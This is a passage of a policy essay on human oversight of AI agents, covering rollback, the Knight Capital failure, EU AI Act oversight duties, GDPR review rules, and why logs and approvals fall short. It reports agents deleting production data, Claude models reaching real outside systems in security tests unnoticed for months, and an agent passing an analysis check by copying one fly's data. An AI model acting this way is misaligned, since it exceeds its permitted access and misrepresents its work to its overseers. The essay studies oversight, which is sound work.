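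Waghmare and Sufi chose these small tests to probe particular claims, so the tests don't show how often undoing goes wrong. They do suggest that the longer one waits to undo an action, the more work is lost. If the administrator of the storage account restores yesterday's snapshot to recover the payroll folder, "export_old", she also removes everything her colleagues have saved today. After two weeks, she would have to choose between the folder and two weeks of everyone's work, unless she can restore the folder separately. A 40-day snapshot therefore doesn't give her 40 days to recover the folder without losing much other work.

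The agent's context needs to be restored too. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which software can always return to an earlier point, from its effects on the world, which are only partly reversible. Restoring one without the other causes new problems. If the administrator restores the deleted files but the agent's context still lists them as gone, the agent may recreate them or continue with a plan that assumes the disk space is free. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores both to the same checkpoint but keeps a memory of the failed attempt, which may help the agent avoid repeating it.

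When nobody can reverse an action, a compensating action can sometimes repair its consequences. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, a database method that divides a long job into steps, gives each step a compensating action, and runs those actions if the job fails. Suppose an agent books a flight, reserves a hotel and emails the itinerary to a client, all for the wrong week. It would work backwards, sending a correction, cancelling the hotel and then cancelling the flight for a fee. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that adapt the idea to agents. SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions as it builds the workflow and runs them in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS keeps a list of executed actions for a separate undo agent to revert.

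Compensation works when a known, limited cost fixes the problem, as the cancellation fee does for the hotel booking. Even after a correction, the client has still read the first email, which may matter little for an itinerary but a great deal for a confidential price. A compensating action can also fail, for instance if the hotel refuses to cancel, so the company needs a person who can take over.

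It is hard to say how many tools fall outside all of this. In a draft catalogue of 536 tools that agents use, Waghmare and Sufi rated 203 as changing something and 115 of those, or 57%, as irreversible. When Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI model's help, however, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and most of the rest were more pessimistic than the draft. The 57% is a share of tools rather than uses, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of actions through its API are irreversible. There is little research on rollback so far. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works, and mechanisms for undoing outside effects are rarer still.

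### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Stock markets have relied for decades on programs that trade faster than anyone can follow, so they have the longest record of stopping and limiting such programs in practice. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the best-known failure in detail.

In late July 2012 the brokerage Knight Capital installed new trading software. A technician left out one of eight servers, and nobody checked. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the setting that had once switched this code on. The old code had relied on a counter to stop it once it had filled a customer's order. Knight had moved that counter in 2005 and never retested the code.

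On the morning of 1 August, 212 customer orders set off the old code, which kept sending orders to the market long after those customer orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and it ultimately lost more than $460 million.

From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", which named the old code. The market opened at 9:30, so staff had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before it cost Knight any money. But Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

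Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up on their monitoring screen. The screen didn't show the limits that applied, raised no automatic alarm and couldn't block an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, which had grown by an average of $148 million a minute. At that pace, an automatic block at $2 million would have halted the trading in about one second.

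Knight's staff searched for the cause while the system stayed connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which triggered the old code there too. The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Companies that run agents need the same guidance, because the people best able to diagnose a fault will usually want to keep the system running while they look.

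### Trading rules after the crash, and before it

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this kind of accident, the SEC's market-access rule (15c3-5), which had applied since July 2011. It requires brokers to have controls that block orders before they reach the market if they would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds or appear mistaken or duplicated. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them each year. Knight hadn't built the control the rule required, and it paid $12 million to settle the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule.

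As a blunter protection, US stock exchanges now halt all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%, except late in the day. At 20%, they close until the next day. These halts give people time to investigate, and nobody has to know the cause before trading stops. They wouldn't have helped with Knight, whose orders pushed individual stocks up and down without causing the whole market to fall sharply.

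The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to set limits before using an algorithm on the number, price and value of its orders and on the size of the positions it can build. A firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, at every trading venue, and to identify which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order. Its monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. Knight's positions grew by about $12 million every five seconds on average, so firms need limits even when alerts are prompt.

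The stop function covers only unexecuted orders. Completed trades stand, so the firm has to sell what it didn't mean to buy. Practice is still not uniform after a decade of such rules. In February 2026, the EU's markets regulator issued a briefing on areas where national supervisors had diverged, including the controls applied before a trade (ESMA, 2026).

Agents' actions differ from stock orders in three ways. Every order has a price, a quantity and a stock, so software can add up millions of them and compare the total with a limit. Agents' actions have no common unit. The request that deleted PocketOS's database would have counted as one action, the same as deleting a scratch file. Orders also reach the market through a small number of brokers and exchanges, whereas an agent may act through a browser, an email account and a key it found on a disk. Finally, a firm that stops in time can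 usually sell unwanted shares at some price, but a company that loses customer records can't buy them back.

Trading controls transfer best to agents that do uniform, countable work, such as issuing refunds or placing purchases. For an agent with broad access to a company's systems, someone first has to decide what to count. A reasonable choice is to count effects, such as records deleted, recipients added or money committed, rather than tool calls.

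### The case against stop switches and rollbacks

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that emergency switches and rollbacks will work for agents. They argue that emergency switches depend on triggers that people can foresee and specify in advance, which is often impossible when an agent acts on its own in new situations. Rollbacks need a clearly defined safe state to return to, and an agent that takes irreversible actions may leave none.

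A trigger can be based on the damage an agent does, whatever the cause, so it can catch some failures that nobody foresaw. Nobody at Knight foresaw that forgotten code on one server would start trading, but a limit on the firm's positions would have caught it. A cap on deletions likewise stops an agent whether it has misread a folder, followed an attacker's hidden instruction or run into a bug. But a trigger doesn't help if nobody has thought to measure the harm. A cap on deletions would not have helped the students whose meetings the professor's agent declined. Nor can a trigger prevent harm done by a single action unless its threshold is set to zero, and then every such action needs approval.

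Rollbacks don't always need an elaborate definition of a safe state. Restoring Lemkin's data to a point before the agent's mistake was good enough. A safe state is harder to define when other people keep working in the same system, because going back to yesterday's version would erase the work they have done since. For messages, payments and published secrets, there may be no safe state to return to, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out.

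But designers can partly choose when an action becomes irreversible, as Railway's change to its API shows. An email system can hold an agent's outgoing messages for ten minutes, and a bank can schedule the agent's payments for the next morning. The delay lets people cancel an action before it takes effect, but only if someone reviews it in time.

Some tasks, such as defending a network against an intruder who moves on within 27 seconds, can't wait ten minutes, so the agent has to act at once. Its owner can still choose which actions it may take without approval. For example, the owner might let it disconnect a suspicious computer, which staff can reconnect, but not wipe its disk.

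## What do laws and official frameworks require?

The owner of an agent can usually decide alone which actions need a person's approval. In the EU, data protection law already restricts that choice when an agent makes important decisions about people. From December 2027, the AI Act will also require human oversight of some agents. Neither law would have required a person's approval for deleting the payroll folder.

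### Which agents does the AI Act cover?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the general rules for AI systems apply to them, though the Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". The Act requires human oversight only for systems it classifies as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that needs an independent safety check, such as a lift, or because it is itself such a product, as many medical devices are. It can also be high-risk because its provider, the party that develops it and markets it under its own name, intends it for a use listed in Annex III. Annex III covers eight areas, including employment, education, access to credit and policing.

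An agent's job therefore matters more than its speed or the damage it could do. The table draws partly on Nannini and colleagues' classification of common agents.

| What the agent does | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Screens and ranks job applicants | Yes | Annex III lists recruitment. |
| Assesses whether people can repay a loan | Yes | Annex III lists creditworthiness. |
| Answers customers and issues refunds | Usually not | It could be if it fed into decisions on credit or insurance. |
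| Writes, tests and deploys code | Usually not | Annex III doesn't list programming. |
| Deletes old files from a storage account | Usually not | Annex III doesn't list file management, even if payroll depends on the files. |

In July 2026, European Union lawmakers narrowed what counts as a safety component. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Software meant only to automate work or save time has no safety function, even inside a regulated product.

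The law firm Arthur Cox reports that under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a company can't take a system out of the high-risk class by having a person approve its results. The draft, which the Commission put out for consultation, also treats a system of several agents as a whole, so a provider presumably couldn't avoid the rules by splitting recruitment among agents that each do a minor task.

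General-purpose agents fit this scheme badly. A provider may market an agent for general office work, and a personnel manager may then tell it to rank 300 job applicants. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties, so this single instruction could make the manager's employer responsible for all of them.

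These duties don't apply yet. Lawmakers postponed them, partly because the technical standards that providers would rely on were late. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 as the start date for the uses in Annex III, 16 months later than planned, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

An agent outside the high-risk class may still have to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The closest thing to an oversight duty for such agents is a requirement about staff knowledge. Providers and deployers (a deployer uses an AI system under its own authority) originally had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Since the July amendments, they only have to take measures that support that understanding.

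### What must the provider build?

Article 14 mainly binds providers. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. Like the formula for an overseer's effect, Article 14 ties oversight to reducing harm, but it sets no minimum catch rate or maximum delay. The EU's trading rules, by contrast, require firms to raise an alert within five seconds.

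Oversight measures have to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system where that is technically feasible, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For an agent that screens job applicants, a hold on every rejection email should be built into the software, while the employer is responsible for choosing a recruiter to review those emails and giving her time to do it.

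Article 14 then lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Ability | What a recruiter would need | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it and detect malfunctions | Records of what the agent did, and totals for different groups of applicants | Each rejection looks sensible, but the pattern discriminates. |
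| Remain aware of automation bias | Practice on cases where the agent is wrong | She knows about the bias and follows the agent anyway. |
| Interpret the output correctly | The application next to the score, and an account of what the score measures | The agent's explanation persuades her without informing her. |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A chance to decide before the rejection goes out | The job has gone to somebody else by the time she objects. |
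| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A switch outside the model that also holds queued emails | The switch stops the model, but the mail server keeps sending. |

A provider could meet the wording of the requirement on automation bias with an on-screen warning. Awareness alone does little to prevent the bias, so a warning would do little to make oversight effective.

For remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance by their faces or other physical traits), Article 14 also bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The second check adds less if both people make the same mistakes. If each wrongly confirms 10% of false matches, both will confirm 1% of them when their errors are unrelated, but 3.7% when their errors have a correlation of 0.3, perhaps because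 the second person sees the first one's answer.

EU or national lawmakers may waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate. The safeguard can therefore be absent where a false match may lead to someone being detained.

### What must the deployer do?

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties of deployers, such as an employer that uses a recruitment agent. The employer must assign oversight of the agent to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the agent and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the agent as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. It must tell affected workers and their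 representatives before introducing the agent at work. Employers that breach these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for small companies.

Requiring that overseers have "authority" and "support" could help them a lot. A recruiter whose manager counts every held email against her arguably has neither. But much of what the employer must do depends on the provider's instructions, which may not cover how the employer uses the agent. For example, the employer might connect the agent to its email, calendar and a background-check service, a combination the provider never tested. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the existing gaps between what model developers, system providers and deployers each know.

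### When nobody can review every action

Article 14 does not specify what "effectively" means for an agent that makes a tool call every three seconds. In a non-binding guide written before the 2026 amendments, AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, usually recommends that high-risk uses have a human in the loop who validates each action, even if there are many. It does not particularly recommend a human on the loop, who corrects the system after it acts, because harm to people's rights may be hard to reverse. Under either arrangement, AESIA wants a way to deactivate the system immediately.

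The text of Article 14 gives this view some support. An overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output "in any particular situation". If an output can't be reversed, the overseer has to be able to reject it before it takes effect, so the software must hold it until she decides. The article also refers to matching oversight measures to an agent's autonomy, which means they should get stronger as the agent does more on its own. On this reading, a provider can't excuse weak oversight by saying that its agent is too fast for people. It has to slow the agent down, hold some of its actions or keep it out of high-risk uses.

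There is also a good case for a more flexible reading. A person can oversee a system while it runs without approving each step, and Article 14 requires only what is appropriate and proportionate. For remote biometric identification, lawmakers required human confirmation before a deployer acts, but they didn't extend that requirement to other systems. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes overseers deciding "if, when and how to intervene", which would make little sense if they had to approve everything. It also calls, where appropriate, for built-in constraints that the system can't override. Even AESIA accepts that human involvement in every decision cycle is often neither possible nor desirable, and that weaker human oversight calls for stricter checks elsewhere.

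Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as an action. Suppose a recruitment agent handles 300 applications a day, makes 20 tool calls for each and proposes to reject 270 applicants. Reviewing all 6,000 calls at 15 seconds each would take 25 hours, and most would only open a document or look up a date. Reviewing the 270 rejections at three minutes each would take 13.5 hours, which two recruiters could manage in a day. AESIA's two examples also concern decisions rather than tool calls. An official examines proposed payments to families one by one, and a doctor validates each insulin dose.

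The strict reading is therefore workable for many high-risk agents if it applies to decisions about people rather than to tool calls such as opening a calendar. That also fits the purpose of Article 14, because an applicant's rights don't depend on how many tool calls the agent makes. The recruiters would also need to see the totals, as with the professor's refused meetings, and the provider's duty to help overseers detect anomalies is a reason to provide those totals.

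An agent that keeps an electricity grid stable may have to act within a second, and waiting for a person's approval could cause a blackout. People can still set the agent's limits beforehand, watch how it performs and hand control to a simpler system if it goes wrong. Unless this counts as effective oversight under Article 14, nobody could lawfully use such an agent, even where it was safer than the alternatives.

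Gardhouse and colleagues are more pessimistic about the Act's whole approach. They think it assumes systems with clear boundaries and fairly stable risks, and that its oversight rules suit agents badly because agents are meant to work largely without people. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts after release in ways that nobody can trace. This might apply to a recruitment agent that uses stored data on past hires to adjust its rankings, if its provider keeps no record of the changes.

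### Can automated review count as human oversight?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight by "natural persons" (human beings), so a classifier can't be the overseer, though it can help make a person's oversight effective. For example, a classifier monitoring a hiring agent might allow interview scheduling, hold every rejection and pause the agent if its rejection rate suddenly doubles. A recruiter would decide the held cases, review a sample of the rest and be able to switch the agent off.

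That arrangement could well comply under the flexible reading. It would be harder to defend if the recruiter saw only the cases the classifier held, because she would have no way to discover what it missed. No court has yet applied Article 14 to an agent, since the article's duties haven't taken effect, so neither reading is settled.

A provider can also present the classifier as part of the risk management that Article 9 separately requires. The provider can then rely on an effective safeguard without having to call it human oversight.

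### The standards are late

Harmonised standards were supposed to give providers more precise answers. European standards bodies write these technical documents at the Commission's request, and a system that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-1, also covers logging and transparency. Nannini and colleagues report that it was still a confidential working draft in early 2026, and that the standards bodies aimed to finish in the last quarter of the year. They also argue that any standard for Article 14 has to address the gap in oversight when an agent takes many steps alone. Providers designing agents have had to guess how the final standard will do this.

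In November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called for more openness about how these standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Openness matters because most providers will probably adopt whatever form of oversight the standard defines as effective. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that industry's role in writing the standards could weaken the limits on agents.

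### Real and token involvement

Data protection law has dealt with nominal oversight for longer. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

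Under 2018 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a company can't avoid the rules on automated decisions by simply having an employee click "confirm" on each one. An employee who routinely applies the machine's results without any real influence on them doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

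In 2023, an appeal court in Amsterdam applied this test to Uber, which had closed drivers' accounts after software flagged them for fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber hadn't made clear what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had.

In the SCHUFA judgment, also from 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered an earlier stage of the process, the calculation of a score. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to meet their payment obligations. After a bank refused someone a loan, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would be left without an explanation, because only the agency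 can explain the score and it would not count as the decision-maker.

The same problem arises when a person signs off on an agent's work after seeing only the last step. If a recruiter interviews only the ten applicants whom the agent ranks highest, the ranking may legally count as the decision about everyone else, even if she chooses freely among those ten. Her belief that she decided independently is weak evidence that she did, because experts in the coin-flip trial mostly failed to notice the agent's influence. The Court didn't say how much reliance counts as strong, and a high approval rate alone wouldn't settle whether a person's reliance meets that standard.

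The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can add detail about what counts as meaningful. The Act also loosened the underlying rule, so companies may now make most significant decisions automatically if they inform people, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

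California's rules are the most concrete. The state's privacy regulator completed them in 2025, and companies that already use automated technology for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027. These include decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education and health care. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the technology's output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

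These tests all concern the reviewer's position and conduct, not how many wrong decisions she prevents. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could override the AI, but their presence didn't prevent discrimination. The tests can identify a reviewer who obviously approves everything without checking, but they can't distinguish a useful reviewer from a qualified one who changes nothing.

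The special rules on automated decisions in the EU, the UK and California do not apply when a company can show real human involvement, which gives companies an incentive to overstate the reviewer's role. The EU's AI Act avoids this problem because a recruitment agent remains high-risk however closely a person reviews its work.

### Most agent actions fall outside these tests

The rules on automated decisions protect individuals from decisions about them, but most of what agents do doesn't involve such decisions. Deleting "export_old" may leave a hundred employees unpaid, but it isn't a decision about any of them. The gym customer who lost her place on a waiting list was the subject of a decision, though hardly one with a legal or similarly significant effect. Changing a program or ordering stock usually falls outside the rules.

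The GDPR does protect the payroll folder in another way. Article 32 requires organisations that hold personal data to secure it in proportion to the risk, which includes, where appropriate, being able to restore it promptly after an incident. A company that can't restore the payroll records its agent deleted may have broken that rule, and may have to report the loss to the data protection authority within 72 hours. The fact that somebody clicked "allow" is no defence. This duty to be able to recover data probably protects the storage account better than a duty to appoint an overseer would. However, it covers only personal data, so it doesn't protect engineering drawings in the next folder.

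### Do oversight rules legitimise systems that people can't supervise?

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, studied 41 policies and found that people are unable to do the oversight the policies require. The promise of human oversight then makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms. It also shifts responsibility for failures onto the officials who use the algorithms, much as responsibility for the Tempe crash fell on the safety operator.

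Before an agency could use an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would also have to review and approve that justification first.

In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Laux (2023) also accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have harmful incentives, but wants institutions that allow for this. Democracies handle fallible officials by limiting their mandates, requiring them to give reasons and letting others review their decisions, and Laux proposes similar principles for people who oversee AI. Defenders of the AI Act can add that it doesn't rely on the overseer alone, since Article 14 is aimed particularly at risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on risk management and accuracy.

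Green's criticism applies most directly to rules that exempt a system if a human reviews its decisions. Article 14 could instead help to put Green's proposal into practice. If tests showed that recruiters miss nearly all of an agent's wrongful rejections, then arguably people couldn't oversee it effectively and its provider couldn't lawfully market it for recruitment. AESIA suggests one such test, a "forced error" mode, which makes the system produce wrong results in a test environment to see whether overseers notice. But if authorities accept a user manual and the name of a responsible employee instead, Article 14 will have the effect Green fears.

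### Voluntary frameworks for agents

Voluntary frameworks also cover the ordinary agents that fall outside these laws. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published one specifically for agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to define which actions require human approval, and names four triggers: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that users set. In the storage account, emptying the bin is irreversible, and a jump from 300 deletions a day to 41,000 is unusual. The administrator might also set a limit that requires approval for any change to a finance folder.

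In May 2026, Singapore brought together experts from companies, universities and government institutes, who took a similar position on agents that summer. Because people can't approve every action in a long chain, the experts call for structured human decisions at defined points, which organisations choose according to how risky, reversible and sensitive each action is. In their view, oversight also includes live monitoring, batch review and help from other AI systems.

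They also divide the work of oversight. Developers should build the means to pause an agent and ask for human input, and deployers should decide when to use them. Whoever runs the software that coordinates several agents should keep oversight consistent when one agent passes work to another. This is more practical than naming one responsible person, because the administrator of a storage account can't add a pause that the developer never built.

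The experts accept AI-assisted oversight more readily than Article 14 does as written, but they warn that people may struggle to understand and verify oversight that AI systems carry out. China's AI Safety and Governance Framework 2.0 puts more emphasis on stopping an agent, with "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for highly autonomous operations. Companies face no fines for ignoring such voluntary guidance, though a customer can write parts of it into a contract.

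Under the experts' approach, agents earn more autonomy as they prove reliable. This is sensible in principle, but a good record can be misleading. If an agent completes 1,000 actions without causing harm, its true rate of harmful actions could still be about 0.3%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. At 20 tool calls a minute, it would build up that record in 50 minutes, and at a 0.3% rate it would take about 29 harmful actions in an eight-hour day. The record may also look clean only because nobody has noticed the damage yet, for example if the agent broke a payroll program that runs once a month. A company that relaxes approval should therefore do so for one kind of action at a time, starting with actions it can undo.

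## Why are policies, logs and sign-offs not enough?

Organizations meet many of the requirements in these laws and frameworks by producing documents. Suppose the company with the storage account has a policy that deletions in production (the live systems and data the business runs on) need approval, a risk assessment from before the agent's launch, a log of every tool call, a record of each approval, and a safety report from the model's developer. The agent can still delete "export_old", even if every document is accurate.

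| Record | What it can show | What it can't show | Can it change an action under way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy | What the company wants and who may decide | Whether anything enforces it | Only if a person or component applies it to that action |
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | Which dangers people considered, and on what assumptions | Whether the assumptions still hold | Only through limits that someone built in because of it |
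| Activity log | Which commands ran, and when | Whether they were right, or whether anyone looked | Only if someone or something watches it and can stop the agent in time |
| Approval record | That somebody clicked "allow" | Whether she read or understood the request | No. Her click could, but the record comes after it |
| Published safety report | What the developer found, and chose to disclose, about a past period | What the agent is doing in this company today | No. It can only inform later decisions |

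### From a sentence to a control

Policies, logs and sign-offs describe an action before or after it happens. They prevent harm only if a person or a component responds to them before the effect becomes permanent. Knight Capital's 97 error emails named the old code well before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

Policies change what people do. An engineer who has read that production deletions need approval may give the agent a key that can't delete anything. But the policy prevents harm here only through the engineer's choice of key, and a colleague who hasn't read the policy may choose differently.

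What the sentence achieves depends on where the company puts it:

- On the intranet, staff can read it, but the agent never receives it.
- In the agent's instructions, the model receives it but may still propose the deletion.
- In a ticket system, staff record their approvals, but the storage service carries out deletions with or without a ticket.
- In the storage service, a component looks for a matching approval and refuses the deletion if it finds none.

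Only the last of these is a control. The component might apply this rule:

*refuse if the files are in production, the request would remove or overwrite them, and no valid approval covers exactly those files*

Writing the rule means settling questions that the sentence left open, such as whether a backup counts as production, whether shortening the time the bin keeps files counts as a deletion, and whether the person who asked for the clean-up may approve it. Two employees could have read the sentence differently for years without noticing.

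Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company supervises its internal use of AI. It lists asynchronous monitoring, which examines activity without delaying it, separately from blocking interventions such as sandboxes and reviews of proposed code changes. Any company could sort its oversight measures this way, and finding many that monitor but none that block would be a warning sign.

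### Four break-ins and a late discovery

A careful risk assessment can still be wrong if it relies on an inaccurate description of the system. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Anyone who assessed the tests from that description would have concluded that no attack could reach a real target. A network that blocked connections to the internet would have prevented the models from reaching those systems.

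The logs recorded the break-ins, but Anthropic was late to notice them. It identified three after scanning about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them on 30 July 2026. In August, while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the company noticed that its search had missed a set of transcripts. These contained a fourth incident, from January, so the evidence had gone unrecognised for about seven months.

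Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, Claude reviewed those, and the search found no further cases as serious. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would have needed about 77 working years. Reviewing logs on this scale therefore depends on automated checks, which also miss things.

### Right numbers, wrong method

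Even a person who opens the log may check the wrong thing. Passi and Singh watched a computational biology team test whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex could do ordinary laboratory analysis. The team ran the agents on set tasks and examined the results and logs only afterwards.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. The agent produced a tidy file with figures within the permitted margin, so it passed. The researchers found only by reviewing the steps that it had used one fly as a stand-in for all the others. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average.

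Suppose the light speeds up three flies by 2, 6 and 10 units. The average is 6, and an agent that copies the middle fly's figure three times also gets 6. But the copied figures no longer show that the flies react very differently, and in the next batch the agent may copy a fly that is far from the average.

The team's lead researcher described another error that is even harder to see. An agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB, another programming language common in laboratories, numbers them from one. If the agent passes data between them without adjusting for this, every label shifts by one video frame, but the code still runs without errors and the graph looks plausible.

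Logs can also be too long to use. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading them would take about 29 minutes at 250 words a minute. A summary by the agent is shorter but can be misleading.

The fly researchers caught the shortcut because they knew the rule "compute per fly, then average" and checked for it. An auditor of the storage account likewise needs to know that a folder must be unused, as well as old, before the agent deletes it. An auditor who checks only that the agent removed 41,000 files without an error will pass the run that destroyed the payroll folder.

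### What does an approval record prove?

In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved 910 dangerous commands. An ordinary approval record would list each of those as a human decision. How much such an entry should reassure an auditor follows from Bayes' rule:

*P(dangerous | approved) = P(approved | dangerous) × P(dangerous) / P(approved)*

Suppose 2 in 1,000 requests are dangerous and a reviewer approves 99% of the harmless ones. If she catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones, as the testers did, about 1.75 in every 1,000 approved requests are dangerous, so an approved request is almost as likely to be dangerous as an unreviewed one. If she catches 90%, the figure falls to 0.2 in 1,000. The approval record looks almost the same in both cases, so the auditor also needs each reviewer's catch rate, for example from planted test actions.

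Requiring people to explain their decisions in writing helps less than it seems to, because experts who had followed an agent's lead rarely mentioned its influence when they justified their choices.

### What outsiders could learn from a safety report

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic gave a low rating to the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it removed nothing.

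Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. As with the fly analysis, the conclusion may have been right for a reason that won't hold next time, because the next models will be more capable.

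Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report alone would have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

More access gives reviewers more evidence to assess. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report for basing its conclusion about AI automating research mainly on a survey of 16 staff. For the August report, Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data on the same subject. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold by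 then.

The public can check less of this work, however. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. The reason is understandable, but readers then have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is still an improvement because METR doesn't sell the models.

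Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is a more basic obstacle. Companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies can already make more testable claims about everyday agents. Instead of "we maintain robust human oversight", which is nearly impossible to disprove, a company could say "our storage service refuses every unapproved deletion", which a single unapproved deletion would disprove.

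Published reports are also slow. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that Anthropic publishes its reports every three to six months and that they don't serve as a "stopping function". The August report covered the period up to 15 July, and the first METR review appeared on 20 October. In the 97 days between those dates, an agent making 20 tool calls a minute around the clock would have made about 2.8 million calls.

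The report did reveal failures that outsiders probably would not have known about otherwise. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Publishing this in August 2026 was too late to protect those chats, but it lets others check whether their own safeguards cover every group of users. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* credits the company with alarming disclosures that nobody had required, including one about unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. If critics treat such disclosures only as admissions of guilt, companies have a reason to disclose less.

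### What documents do well

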